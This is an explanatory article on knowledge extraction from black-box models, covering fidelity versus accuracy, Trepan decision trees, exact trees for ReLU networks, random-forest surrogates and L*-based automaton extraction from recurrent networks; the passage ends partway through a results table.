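# Extracting knowledge from black-box models, and what comparing models reveals about what they learned

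## What it means to extract knowledge from a model

A bank that uses a machine-learned model for loan decisions receives an estimated risk of default for each applicant and refuses the loan if the estimate is above a cut-off. A hospital that runs a model over its patient records receives a similar number for each patient. These numbers may be very accurate, but they come without reasons. The loan officer cannot tell whether the applicant's debts, age or postcode raised the estimate, and inspecting the model's internals rarely helps because they are typically a long list of numerical weights.

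Knowledge extraction is the attempt to turn a black-box model into something a person can read, such as a set of if-then rules, a decision tree, a formula or a description in words. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the work back to 1988, when Gallant published a routine for reading rules out of a simple neural network. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capability for explanation. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) collected 132 extraction methods. It defines an extraction method as a procedure that takes a trained predictor and returns symbolic knowledge that reflects the predictor's behaviour "with high fidelity".

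### The vocabulary

A black box is a model whose outputs an investigator can see but whose internal computation is hidden or too complex to read. A vendor may keep even a simple model secret, while a bank may own every weight of a network and still be unable to say what it computes. A query is an input that the investigator chooses and sends to the model to see the output. A surrogate is a simpler, readable model fitted to the black box's outputs rather than to the true outcomes. For example, a surrogate for a bank's lending model learns from which applicants the model refused, not from which applicants defaulted. Distillation is the more general practice of training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can be as unreadable as its teacher; when it is readable, it is a surrogate.

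Accuracy is agreement with the true outcomes. Fidelity is agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the model's, measured on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is stricter, because it requires the surrogate to be right about what the model computes, including on inputs where nobody measured fidelity. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone who leaves the telephone field empty, but every applicant in the bank's records filled it in. A surrogate fitted to those records can have perfect fidelity on them and still lack the telephone rule.

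Authors use these words differently. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on how to measure the quality of explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) use "fidelity" for the more demanding property, that an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning". Their counts suggest that researchers seldom look beyond outputs when testing surrogates for this property: 34 publications propose tests that compare a surrogate's outputs with the model's, and three propose tests that look at internals. They found no test for surrogates that starts from a known right answer. They think this is probably because several equivalent surrogates may exist for one model, which makes it hard to name a single correct one.

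### What the investigator can reach

An investigator is in the weakest position when she has only recorded scores, such as a file of past applicants with the number each received. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, counts even this as black-box access and gives the ratings of a hiring algorithm as an example. But she can learn much less from a file than from a live model. If the high earners in the file all live in the same few postcodes, no analysis of it can separate the effect of income from the effect of postcode. If she can query the model freely, she can submit the same applicant twice, changing only the postcode. She can also test the effect of leaving the telephone field empty, if she thinks to try it.

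The next level of access adds output probabilities, which show whether a model that answered "refuse" put the risk just over the cut-off or far over it. For language models, which produce text by sampling, probabilities also make evaluation more efficient. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators who have them can estimate performance directly instead of relying on sampled answers. The highest level gives access to the weights and the activations, which are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, so this level includes the previous one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* compares the black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and the auditor with the weights to someone who may also inspect every component.

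These levels are usually called black-, grey- and white-box access, but papers define grey-box access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines it as a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as activations or sampling probabilities, and counts fine-tuning (training the model further) as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* counts fine-tuning as grey-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts and traces of what the system did but cannot see the model's internals, like a company that deploys somebody else's model. The term "grey-box audit" therefore means little unless its author specifies what the auditor had access to.

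### Reading the units or collecting answers

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted extraction methods by much the same question. In their taxonomy, as Zhou summarises it, decompositional methods extract rules from each unit inside the network and then combine them. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and, in the simplest case, switches on if the sum passes a threshold. For example, a unit might have three yes/no inputs (a missed payment, no steady job, a large existing debt), weights of 3, 2 and 2, and a threshold of 3.5. Any two "yes" inputs pass the threshold but no single one does, so the unit amounts to the rule "at least two of these three", known as an m-of-n rule. Doing this for every unit and substituting the rules of earlier units into those of later ones gives a set of rules that runs from the network's inputs to its output. Real units are harder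 to convert into rules, since they can have hundreds of inputs and switch on gradually.

Pedagogical methods treat the network as what Ciatto and colleagues call an oracle, fitting rules to its outputs without examining its units. Trepan grows a decision tree this way. Eclectic methods combine this approach with unit-by-unit analysis. In 1998 Tickle and colleagues added a compositional class, mainly for methods that extract finite automata from recurrent networks. These methods neither work unit by unit nor treat the network as opaque.

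A pedagogical method can in principle work on any model that maps inputs to predictions, whereas a decompositional one works only on a particular kind, such as a network with a fixed number of layers. That generality may help explain why nearly half of the 132 methods are pedagogical. However, a method that only collects answers gives no information about inputs that nobody sent. A decompositional method would find the weight on the telephone field even if no applicant had left it empty.

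Zhou cites a proof that extracting rules from trained networks is in many cases NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. The same holds for learning the rules directly from the data. Most of the methods that Ciatto and colleagues reviewed handle only classifiers, and the vast majority require structured data, essentially tables. They found no methods designed for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, and they found runnable software for only 27 of the 132 methods.

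### Measuring agreement

For a model that gives labels, fidelity is a simple share:

fidelity = 1 − (share of test cases on which surrogate and model give different labels)

Accuracy has the same formula with the true outcomes in place of the model's labels. For a model that gives scores, the usual measure is R-squared:

R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between the model's scores and the surrogate's) / (variance of the model's scores)

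A value of 1 means the surrogate and the model give identical scores, and a value of 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the model's average score.

A surrogate with 90% fidelity can be more accurate than the model it imitates, less accurate, or equally accurate. Suppose a bank's model correctly predicts a yes/no outcome for 80 of 100 applicants, and the surrogate agrees with the model on 90. The two differ on ten applicants, and because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time. If the model is right on all ten, the surrogate is right on only 70 of the 100. If the model is wrong on all ten, the surrogate is right on 90. If each is right on five, both are right on 80 overall, so equal accuracy does not prove that they agree.

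A second surrogate with 90% fidelity may disagree with the model on ten other applicants than the first does. The two surrogates would then contradict each other on 20 of the 100 cases. They can lead to different explanations of why the bank refuses people, and because their fidelity is equal, it can't be used to choose between them.

Fidelity is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the model accepts 90 of 100 applicants, the rule "accept everyone" has a fidelity of 90% but doesn't explain how the model decides whom to accept.

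### Zhou's two purposes

Andrews and colleagues proposed judging extracted rules on four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency (rules from different training sessions classify the test cases alike) and comprehensibility (the number of rules and the number of conditions in each). Zhou noticed that the first two can conflict. When the network gets a case wrong, rules cannot both match its answer (fidelity) and give the correct one (accuracy). He had encountered this conflict with an algorithm that he and two colleagues published in 2003. One configuration gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another gave the reverse, and the four criteria did not determine which to prefer.

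Zhou argues that researchers had been confusing two goals. The first, which he calls rule extraction *using* neural networks, is to obtain a good predictor that people can read. A bank that wants a printed scorecard it can defend has this goal. It benefits if the scorecard corrects some of the network's mistakes, so fidelity to the network should not be a criterion. The second, which he calls rule extraction *for* neural networks, is to understand the network. A bank that has to explain why its model rejected an applicant needs this. A rule that would have correctly accepted her doesn't explain the rejection, so fidelity is essential and accuracy should not be a criterion.

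Zhou goes further and argues that when the goal is to understand the network, rules more accurate than the network are undesirable. If the rules are right on 85 cases in a test set and the network is right on 80, the two must differ on at least five. Researchers had observed several times that extracted rules generalised better than the networks they came from. The higher accuracy is useful for prediction, but it also shows that the rules do not fully reproduce the network's behaviour.

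### A close match that predicts badly

Zhou's argument does not depend on experiments, but Eshbaugh (2025) ran some in *Faithful to What?*, using models that predict scores instead of labels. For each dataset, he compared three models: a linear regression trained on the data, a neural network trained on the same data, and a linear surrogate trained to reproduce the network's outputs. He measured the surrogate's fidelity by R-squared.

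On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the readable surrogate matched the network closely, with a fidelity of 0.92. But it predicted the true costs less accurately than both the network and a plain linear regression fitted without using the network. The surrogate's R-squared was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the regression.

It is not very surprising that the surrogate predicts true costs less well than the plain regression. The regression minimises squared error on the true costs in its training data, so on those data a linear model fitted to any other target can at best tie with it. The size of the gap is harder to explain. If both models were exact least-squares fits on the data used for scoring, the 0.11 gap could only come from a linear pattern in the network's errors. Those errors total 0.13, so a simple linear correction would have raised the network's score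 to about 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical costs. Differences between the fitting and scoring data may account for part of the gap, and the insurance figures have no error range. The 0.67 figure therefore deserves less weight than the general point that the network's advantage over a linear formula lies in the behaviour the surrogate leaves out. Even a high-fidelity surrogate cannot show what the network learned beyond a linear formula.

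In one test, a network fitted an artificial curve, y = x·sin(x) plus noise, almost perfectly (0.98). The surrogate was a straight line, which cannot follow this curve because the curve is symmetrical about zero. The surrogate's fidelity was −0.01, correctly showing that it did not match the network.

The third dataset, on Californian house prices, is more troubling for anyone relying on fidelity. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and tested them on that range and on the poorest and richest tenths. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle and at the top. Yet the surrogate predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle and better at the top, because the network's own typical error rose from 0.52 in the middle to 0.93 at the top. In the poorest tenth, fidelity itself fell to 0.29, so the surrogate described the network tolerably for some homes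 but badly for others.

### Setting two models side by side

We can learn from a difference between two models even when nobody understands either of them. Suppose the bank replaces last year's model with a new one and runs the same 10,000 applicants through both. The decision changes for 300 of them, most of whom are self-employed. The bank still cannot say how either model arrives at a score, but it now knows which applicants the new model treats differently, and it can study those 300 cases instead of all 10,000.

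Accuracy figures would often miss such a difference. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that many real prediction tasks have no single best model, and that models with nearly identical performance can rely on different features. An investigator can look for those features by extracting rules from both models and comparing them, which Ciatto and colleagues list among the benefits of extraction. But two surrogates of the same model, each with 90% fidelity, can differ on 20 of the 100 applicants, so a difference between the surrogates of two models may not reflect a difference between the models themselves. It is safer to check each supposed difference against the models' own outputs, or to compare their internals directly, as crosscoders do by learning a single dictionary of internal features for both models.

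Listing the differences between two models does not reveal the rules they share. If last year's model and the new one both refuse everyone with an empty telephone field, that rule will not appear among the 300 changed decisions.

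## Decision trees extracted from neural networks and forests

A decision tree sorts cases by a sequence of tests. A loan applicant starts at the top of the tree (the root), where the test might be whether she has ever missed a payment. The result sends her down one of two branches to another test, and so on until she reaches a leaf, which holds a decision. Trees are a popular form of surrogate because people can follow these paths by hand. Programs that learn trees from data, such as C4.5 and CART, build them from the root down. At each branching point, or node, they choose the test that best separates the classes, then do the same for the cases on each branch.

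This procedure runs short of data near the bottom of the tree. If each test splits the cases evenly, only about 31 of 1,000 applicants reach each branch after five tests, and the program must choose the sixth test from those 31. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, pointed out that this limit doesn't apply when the tree is meant to describe a network, because the network can label as many new cases as the investigator wants. Their algorithm, Trepan, is a pedagogical method, so it uses the network only to answer queries.

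### How Trepan grows a tree

Trepan first replaces the training examples' true labels with the network's predictions. It then requires a minimum number of examples at a node before choosing a test there. The minimum was 1,000 in the experiments, so if only 31 training examples reach a node, Trepan generates the other 969. It draws each feature's value at random from that feature's own distribution in the training data, subject to the tests on the path to the node, and the network labels the resulting example.

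Trepan draws the features separately and ignores the relations between them, so it may generate a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The network will label this example too, and the tree may include tests for people who cannot exist. Trepan would also miss the telephone rule, because it never generates an empty field if the training data contain none.

Trepan's tests are m-of-n rules ("at least m of these n conditions"). An ordinary tree needs five single-condition tests to express a two-of-three rule. Trepan builds each test by greedy search, starting from the best single condition, such as "missed payment", and then trying to add conditions while either keeping the required number or raising it by one. For example, it could move to "missed payment and no steady job" (two of two), then add "large debt" and require two of the three. It scores candidates by how much they reduce uncertainty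 about the network's answer, with a correction for how finely they divide the cases.

Most tree programs finish one branch before starting another. Trepan instead expands the node with the highest value of

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases. Suppose 40% of applicants reach node A, where the tree already matches the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach node B, where it matches 60% of the time. The priorities are 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 for A and 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 for B, so Trepan expands B first although fewer applicants reach it. The product is the share of all applicants on whom the tree and the network disagree at that node. Perfecting the tree below B would therefore raise overall fidelity by four percentage points, against two for A.

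A node becomes a leaf once enough queries show, with high confidence, that the network classifies nearly all cases there the same way. Trepan also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests. This limit makes the order of expansion matter, since low-priority nodes may never get a test.

### The 1995 experiments

Craven and Shavlik tried Trepan on four problems: diagnosing heart disease (303 examples), recognising promoters in DNA (468), recognising protein-coding regions in DNA (20,000) and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes (435). The networks were small, with at most 40 hidden units. The table compares Trepan's trees with trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data. All percentages come from held-out test cases.

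| Data set | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Tests (Trepan / C4.5) | Conditions (Trepan / C4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 | 20.8 / 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 | 23.8 / 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 | 36.0 / 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 | 20.8 / 20.1 |

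Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoters problem. ID2-of-3, which used the same kind of m-of-n test but learned from the original data, was also less accurate than Trepan on all four, so the tests alone don't explain the gain. It probably came from the network's predictions, which gave Trepan more cases to learn from.

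The seemingly high fidelity figures lack a baseline, because Craven and Shavlik did not report how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks. However, the accuracies limit what that agreement could have been. On the voting data, the network was wrong on 7.8% of cases and the C4.5 tree on 10.8%, so the two disagreed on at most 18.6%. The C4.5 tree, which was learned without access to the network, therefore had a fidelity of at least 81.4%. On promoters, the same reasoning gives a C4.5 fidelity between 75.0% and 93.8%. Trepan's 85.7% lies inside that range, so the C4.5 tree may have agreed with the network more often than Trepan's tree did.

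The figures also show how many of the network's mistakes the tree reproduced. On promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4% of cases, Trepan's tree was wrong on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so both were wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2, or about 3.8%. The tree therefore reproduced about 40% of the network's errors, compared with about 83% on the voting data. Failing to reproduce the other errors counts against the promoter tree if the goal is to describe the network itself, which Zhou calls rule extraction for neural networks.

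Trepan's trees had fewer tests than C4.5's on all four problems, but an m-of-n test lists several conditions, and Trepan's trees had more conditions in total on three of the four. Craven and Shavlik used these counts as a stand-in for comprehensibility, which they considered hard to measure. They did not test the trees on readers.

### How fidelity depends on size

Craven and Shavlik set a size limit because they expected that some networks would take very large trees to describe closely. An invented case shows why. Suppose a model refuses an applicant whenever her debt exceeds her income, and both quantities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An ordinary tree compares one quantity at a time with a fixed number, so it can only approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase. A staircase of k equal steps takes 2k − 1 tests, and its fidelity is

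fidelity = 1 − 1/(4k)

A tree with one test agrees with the model on 75% of cases, three tests give 87.5%, 19 give 97.5% and 49 give 99%. Halving the disagreement roughly doubles the number of tests. A reader who saw the 49-test tree would conclude that the model was complicated, although "debt exceeds income" describes it perfectly. The size of an extracted tree depends on the kind of test it can use as well as on the model.

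### Exact trees for ReLU networks

A decision tree can match some neural networks exactly if its tests can compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a number. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) gives a conversion for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on and which are off, the hidden layers are linear and the network reduces to a single linear formula. The whole network therefore consists of linear pieces, one for each on/off pattern that can occur.

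The exact tree has one level of tests for each hidden unit, and each test is whether that unit's sum is positive. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, which compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and let the output be the sum of the two units. There are four on/off patterns:

- If only the first unit is on, the output is x₁ − x₂.
- If only the second is on, the output is x₂ − x₁.
- If both are off, the inputs are equal and the output is 0.
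- Both cannot be on, because x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

For inputs of 0 or 1, this network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Nguyen and colleagues use the same function in their worked example. In deeper networks, a second-layer unit takes its inputs from the first layer. The path down the tree has already fixed which first-layer units are on, so the algorithm can substitute their formulas and rewrite the second-layer unit's test in terms of a weighted sum of the original inputs.

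A network with H hidden units gives a tree with 2^H leaves. Nguyen and colleagues ran their benchmarks on networks with two layers of five units, which give up to 1,024 leaves. A network with 40 hidden units, the largest size in the Trepan experiments, would give about a trillion. No input can reach many of these leaves, like the fourth pattern above. With two inputs, for example, five first-layer units divide the plane with five lines into at most 16 regions, so at least half of the 32 patterns never occur. Pruning the impossible patterns shortens the tree without changing any output, but the number of possible patterns can still be enormous.

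Because the conversion is exact, the extracted trees have the same accuracy as the networks. On a benchmark data set called balance, both averaged 95.1%, while ordinary trees fitted to the networks' answers scored 78.0%. On another, called skin, the networks and the exact trees averaged only 94.4%, while a tree learned directly from the data reached 99.9%.

An exact tree is faithful on every input, so it would contain the telephone rule, but the rule would be hard to find. If the bank's network has 20 inputs and ten hidden units, each path has ten tests, each test may be a sum of 20 weighted terms, and the leaf holds one more formula. The tree is the network's arithmetic rearranged. Nguyen and colleagues also propose a compromise that fits an ordinary tree to the outputs of the last hidden layer and then rewrites its tests in terms of the inputs. This method produced smaller trees and scored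 92.3% on the balance data.

### Surrogates for random forests

A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data, with each split chosen from a random subset of the features. The forest averages the trees' predictions or takes a vote. A person can read one tree, but not 500 together. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve ways of replacing a 500-tree forest with something simpler.

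Nine of the methods learn only from the forest's predictions, as Trepan does from a network's. They include a CART tree, a linear regression (the simplest additive model) and SLIM, which grows a small tree with a separate linear formula in each leaf. Some of the nine produce weighted sets of rules. The other three methods use the forest's own trees. MRT picks the tree that is most similar, on average, to the others. ART builds a new tree that resembles the forest's trees as closely as possible. inTrees turns paths through the trees into if-then rules and keeps a short ordered list.

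Mairhöfer and colleagues ran these comparisons on 67 benchmark data sets and on 11 artificial problems where they knew which features affected the outcome. Where the software allowed, they required every leaf to hold at least a tenth of the training cases, so that no method could do best simply by growing a huge tree. They measured each surrogate's fidelity, size, accuracy and running time, and whether it used the same features as the forest. On the artificial problems, they also counted the relevant and irrelevant features in each surrogate.

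No method did best on everything. For numeric outcomes, SLIM had the highest fidelity on 23 of 28 benchmark data sets. Its leaf formulas can follow a slope that an ordinary tree has to approximate in steps. For classification, inTrees had the best average rank for fidelity. ART gave the smallest trees, with two to five splits on the artificial problems, but its fidelity was generally lower.

A surrogate could have high fidelity to the forest and still rely on different features. In one artificial problem, the outcome followed an exclusive-or rule, and 18 of the 20 features had no direct effect on it. RuleFit, one of the rule-based methods, matched the forest's predictions best but used noticeably different features. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that high fidelity alone does not justify treating a surrogate's decisions as the forest's own.

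The opposite failure occurred on a problem with eight relevant and 92 irrelevant features, where MRT came closest to the forest's use of features but had the lowest fidelity. Its tree had 671 splits and used every irrelevant feature. Node Harvest, another rule-based method, found 87.5% of the relevant features and no irrelevant ones. It is therefore the better guide to the data, but not necessarily to the forest. If a forest relies partly on irrelevant features, an auditor would want to know, and a surrogate that omits them would not show it.

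The rankings call for some caution. The size measure counts SLIM's splits but not the coefficients in its leaves, so SLIM looks simpler than it is. The software for six of the twelve methods handled only numerical outcomes, and Node Harvest produced results for just 13 of the 28 numerical benchmarks.

### Unstable splits

Mairhöfer and colleagues advise choosing a stable surrogate, but they did not measure stability. Trees are prone to instability because the program must pick one test at each node, even when two are almost tied. Suppose that, over all possible applicants, "missed payment" agrees with the bank's model 90.0% of the time and "overdrawn account" 89.8%, and that the two tests give different results for one applicant in ten. In a sample of 1,000, "missed payment" leads by two applicants on average, but chance typically moves the gap by about ten, so the choice of root is close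 to random.

Whichever test the program picks for the root, fidelity hardly changes, but the explanation changes from "the model refuses people who missed payments" to "the model refuses people with overdrafts". The rest of the tree can change as well, because the program chooses every later test based on the cases that the root sends down each branch.

More queries help, because a larger sample reduces the effect of chance. In this example, though, Trepan would need about 100,000 queries, a hundred times its minimum, before the average lead was twice the typical chance variation. More queries also don't remove systematic preferences. CART tends to favour features with many possible cut-off points, because they offer more chances to find a split that looks good.

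One remedy is to grow many trees and keep only the rules that recur. SIRUS, one of the rule-based methods in the comparison, restricts the cut-off points to a few fixed values and keeps only rules that appear often across its trees, so it may drop rare rules that the model uses. An investigator with a single tree can do something similar by repeating the extraction on several fresh samples, which is particularly useful before comparing the trees of two models.

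### Can people use an extracted tree?

The number of tests and conditions in a tree is only a proxy for whether people can use it. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tested this with 50 people. Their method records the states visited and actions taken by an agent that learned to play a video game by reinforcement learning, then fits a tree or a regression to them as a surrogate for the agent. Participants received a tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, and asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues conclude that the method preserves human comprehension and trust.

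However, the study scored participants against the tree's output, not the agent's, so a correct answer shows only that someone can follow a tree, not that they understand the agent. The tree's inputs were 16 numbers from an image-processing network, with no known meaning. One question gave feature 2 as 6,187.522, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 12 as 6,892.513. A person can answer it correctly by making a few comparisons with printed thresholds, without learning anything about Ms. Pac-Man. All participants also used the same tree, so the study cannot show whether a tree is easier to use than another kind of surrogate.

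The Ms. Pac-Man tree in *ReShap* also cannot be used to answer the questions, because it begins with a test on feature 13 and the questions give no value for that feature. The questions fit a tree in an earlier paper, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), by Qian, Nguyen and colleagues. That tree tests features 12, 4 and 2 against thresholds in the thousands, and leads to action 7 for the state above. It came from an older method that fitted the tree to only 36 constructed states. The participants probably worked with this older tree. If so, their answers and trust ratings do not concern the trees that the 2026 method produces.

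The game results in *ReShap* are more informative. One Ms. Pac-Man agent always took the same action, so every surrogate matched it perfectly, and that result can't be used to judge the method. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, a tree agreed with one agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's score. A logistic regression agreed in 73% of states and earned 198.4%. A single wrong action changes every state that follows, so the share of matching actions poorly predicts how well a surrogate will play.

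LunarLander's features are physical quantities such as speed and angle, which makes its trees far easier to interpret. The root of one tree tests the craft's vertical speed, and one path below it fires the main engine when the craft is falling fast. A reader can check this rule against common sense, but the human study used only Ms. Pac-Man.

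## Finite automata extracted from recurrent networks

A decision tree takes a fixed list of inputs, such as income, debt and age, but many models read sequences of any length, such as a payment history or a line of text. The usual readable surrogate for these models is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. The current state and the next symbol determine the next state, and the automaton accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. For example, the rule "refuse anyone who has ever missed two payments in a row" needs three states: the last payment was not missed, the last payment was missed but not the one before, and two payments in a row have been missed. Once the automaton reaches the third state, it stays there. The set of strings that an automaton accepts is its language.

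Like a finite automaton, a recurrent network reads one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a state vector, which can contain hundreds of numbers, and a classifier uses the final vector to accept or reject the sequence. Extracting an automaton means finding a small number of states that can represent all those vectors.

### How L* learns an automaton

The standard algorithm is L*, which Angluin (1987) published in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*. It sends two kinds of query to a "teacher". A membership query is a string, and the teacher reports whether it belongs to the language. An equivalence query is a complete candidate automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string that the candidate classifies wrongly.

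L* keeps the answers in a table whose rows are strings and whose columns are endings. Each cell holds the answer for the row's string followed by the column's ending. If two rows differ, the strings must lead to different states, because adding the same ending to both can produce different answers. L* provisionally treats strings with identical rows as leading to the same state. It then extends the string for each known state by each possible symbol, and adds a new state whenever an extended string's row matches no known state. Once every extension matches a known state, the table defines a full automaton, which L* submits as an equivalence query. A counterexample supplies a new ending, which is added as a column and reveals at least one more state.

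If some finite automaton describes the language and the teacher always answers correctly, L* ends with the smallest such automaton. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of symbols and the length of the longest counterexample. For a target with n states, L* submits at most n − 1 wrong candidates, since each counterexample adds a state. Letting the learner choose its queries makes a large difference, because finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of labelled strings is NP-hard in general, as Adriaensen and Maene (2024) note in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*.

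### A worked example

One example is the language of strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's (zero counts as even). L* starts with the empty string as its only state and the empty ending as its only column. It queries the empty string and its two extensions, a and b. The row for b matches the row for the empty string, so b leads back to the same state. The row for a doesn't match, so L* makes a its second state and queries the extensions aa and ab.

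| String | In the language? | What L* does with the row |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | first state |
| b | yes | matches the first state |
| a | no | matches nothing, so becomes the second state |
| aa | yes | matches the first state |
| ab | no | matches the second state |

Every extension now matches a state, and the table defines this machine:

| State | After a | After b | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
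| Even (start) | Odd | Even | yes |
| Odd | Even | Odd | no |

L* submits the machine and the teacher confirms it, after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

The first candidate can be wrong. Suppose the language contained the strings whose number of a's is divisible by three. The answers for a, aa and ab would all be "no", so L* would submit a two-state machine that accepts only strings without any a. The teacher might return aaa as a counterexample. L* could then add the ending "a" as a column, which gives the missing third state by separating a from aa, because aa followed by a is in the language and a followed by a is not.

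### Testing a candidate against a network

A trained network can answer membership queries as easily as it answered Trepan's queries about loan applicants, but it cannot answer equivalence queries. There are infinitely many strings, the network classifies them one at a time, and its state vectors don't form a short list that someone could check. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), who applied L* to recurrent networks in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, say that answering equivalence queries for a network is probably intractable. Anyone who uses L* on a network therefore needs a substitute for these queries.

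The simplest substitute is random testing. Suppose the candidate and the network disagree on more than a share e of strings. The probability that m independent random strings all miss the disagreement is then less than (1 − e)^m. To push this probability below d, it is enough to take

m = (1/e) × ln(1/d)

An error of 1% (e = 0.01) and a confidence of 95% (d = 0.05) require about 300 strings. If the candidate and the network agree on all 300, the investigator can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most 1% of strings. L* may submit several candidates in one run, and each test could accept a bad one. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten candidates, the investigator needs d = 0.005, or about 530 strings per test. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987) compares equivalence queries with this weaker standard, known as probably approximately correct identification.

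The bound holds only for the distribution that the investigator sampled, which can make it nearly useless. For example, in the language of balanced parentheses with letters scattered among them, a string of ten symbols drawn at random from the 26 letters and two parentheses is balanced and nested at least three deep about once in three million draws. An automaton that handles only two levels of nesting would almost certainly pass the test with 300 such random strings. Its error on random strings is indeed far below 1%, but it lacks the rule that defines the language.

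Engineers face the same problem when they learn automata from software systems. *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) notes that when tests replace the perfect teacher, the learned model is guaranteed to match the system only on the sequences tested.

### Using the network's internal states

Weiss and colleagues replaced random testing with a search guided by the network's state vectors, which requires access to its internals. They divide the space of vectors into regions, starting with only one, and treat each region as a state of a second automaton, called the abstraction. To find where a region leads on a given symbol, they take one vector from it, feed the symbol to the network in that state, and see which region the new vector falls in.

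Comparing two finite automata is easy because they have only finitely many pairs of states to visit. The method traverses the candidate and the abstraction together, trying short strings first, and checks the network's classification along the way. If the network and the candidate classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample.

The other possibility is a conflict between the two automata. Suppose the candidate puts the strings a and aa in different states, while the abstraction puts both in one region. The candidate is the smallest automaton for its language, so some ending must lead to acceptance from one of these states and rejection from the other. The method adds that ending to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network classifies either extended string differently from the candidate, that string is a counterexample for L*. If the network and the candidate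 match on both, the region was too coarse, and a standard classifier (a support-vector machine) splits it in two.

The network itself has classified every counterexample, so none of them can be false. Every state in the extracted automaton therefore reflects a real distinction in the network's behaviour. But the candidate and the abstraction can agree even when neither matches the network, because the abstraction uses one vector to represent a whole region, and other vectors in that region may behave differently.

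This happened at least once in the experiments. The researchers trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages whose smallest automata had five or ten states, and in 36 cases the method returned exactly the intended language. But for one network trained on a five-state language, the method accepted a two-state automaton. That automaton agreed with the network on only about 80% of strings, judging by the average for its group of three.

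### Perfect scores and short mistakes

The method did well on the seven Tomita languages, simple languages over 0 and 1 that researchers often use to test extraction. Their automata have at most five states. Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each language and recovered all seven automata, each in under two seconds. An older approach, from 1996, divides the range of each number in the state vector into equal intervals before extraction starts. Even with two intervals per number, a vector of 50 numbers gives 2^50 cells. On the random ten-state languages, this approach often produced automata with over 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

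They compared their guided search directly with random testing on two networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,700 training strings correctly, with nesting up to 11 levels. Nearly every candidate automaton recognized balanced parentheses up to some fixed depth, and each counterexample led L* to add one or more levels. After 400 seconds, guided search had reached depth 8 on both networks, and its automata matched the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. Random testing had reached depths of 2 and 3, and its automata matched the networks on 87% and 94% of the strings. Guided search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted.

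Such errors also appeared in three networks that had scored 100% on both their training strings and 2,000 separate test strings. The languages were simple email addresses, strings with the digits 1 to 5 in order among letters, and unnested lists in JSON, a common data format. The table gives one wrongly accepted string for each network and the last automaton that L* proposed within 400 seconds.

| Language | Training strings | Wrongly accepted | States in last automaton | Agreement with network on training strings |
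|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 40,000 | `25.net` | 134 | close to chance |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order | 20,000 | `aca11` | 118 | 100% |
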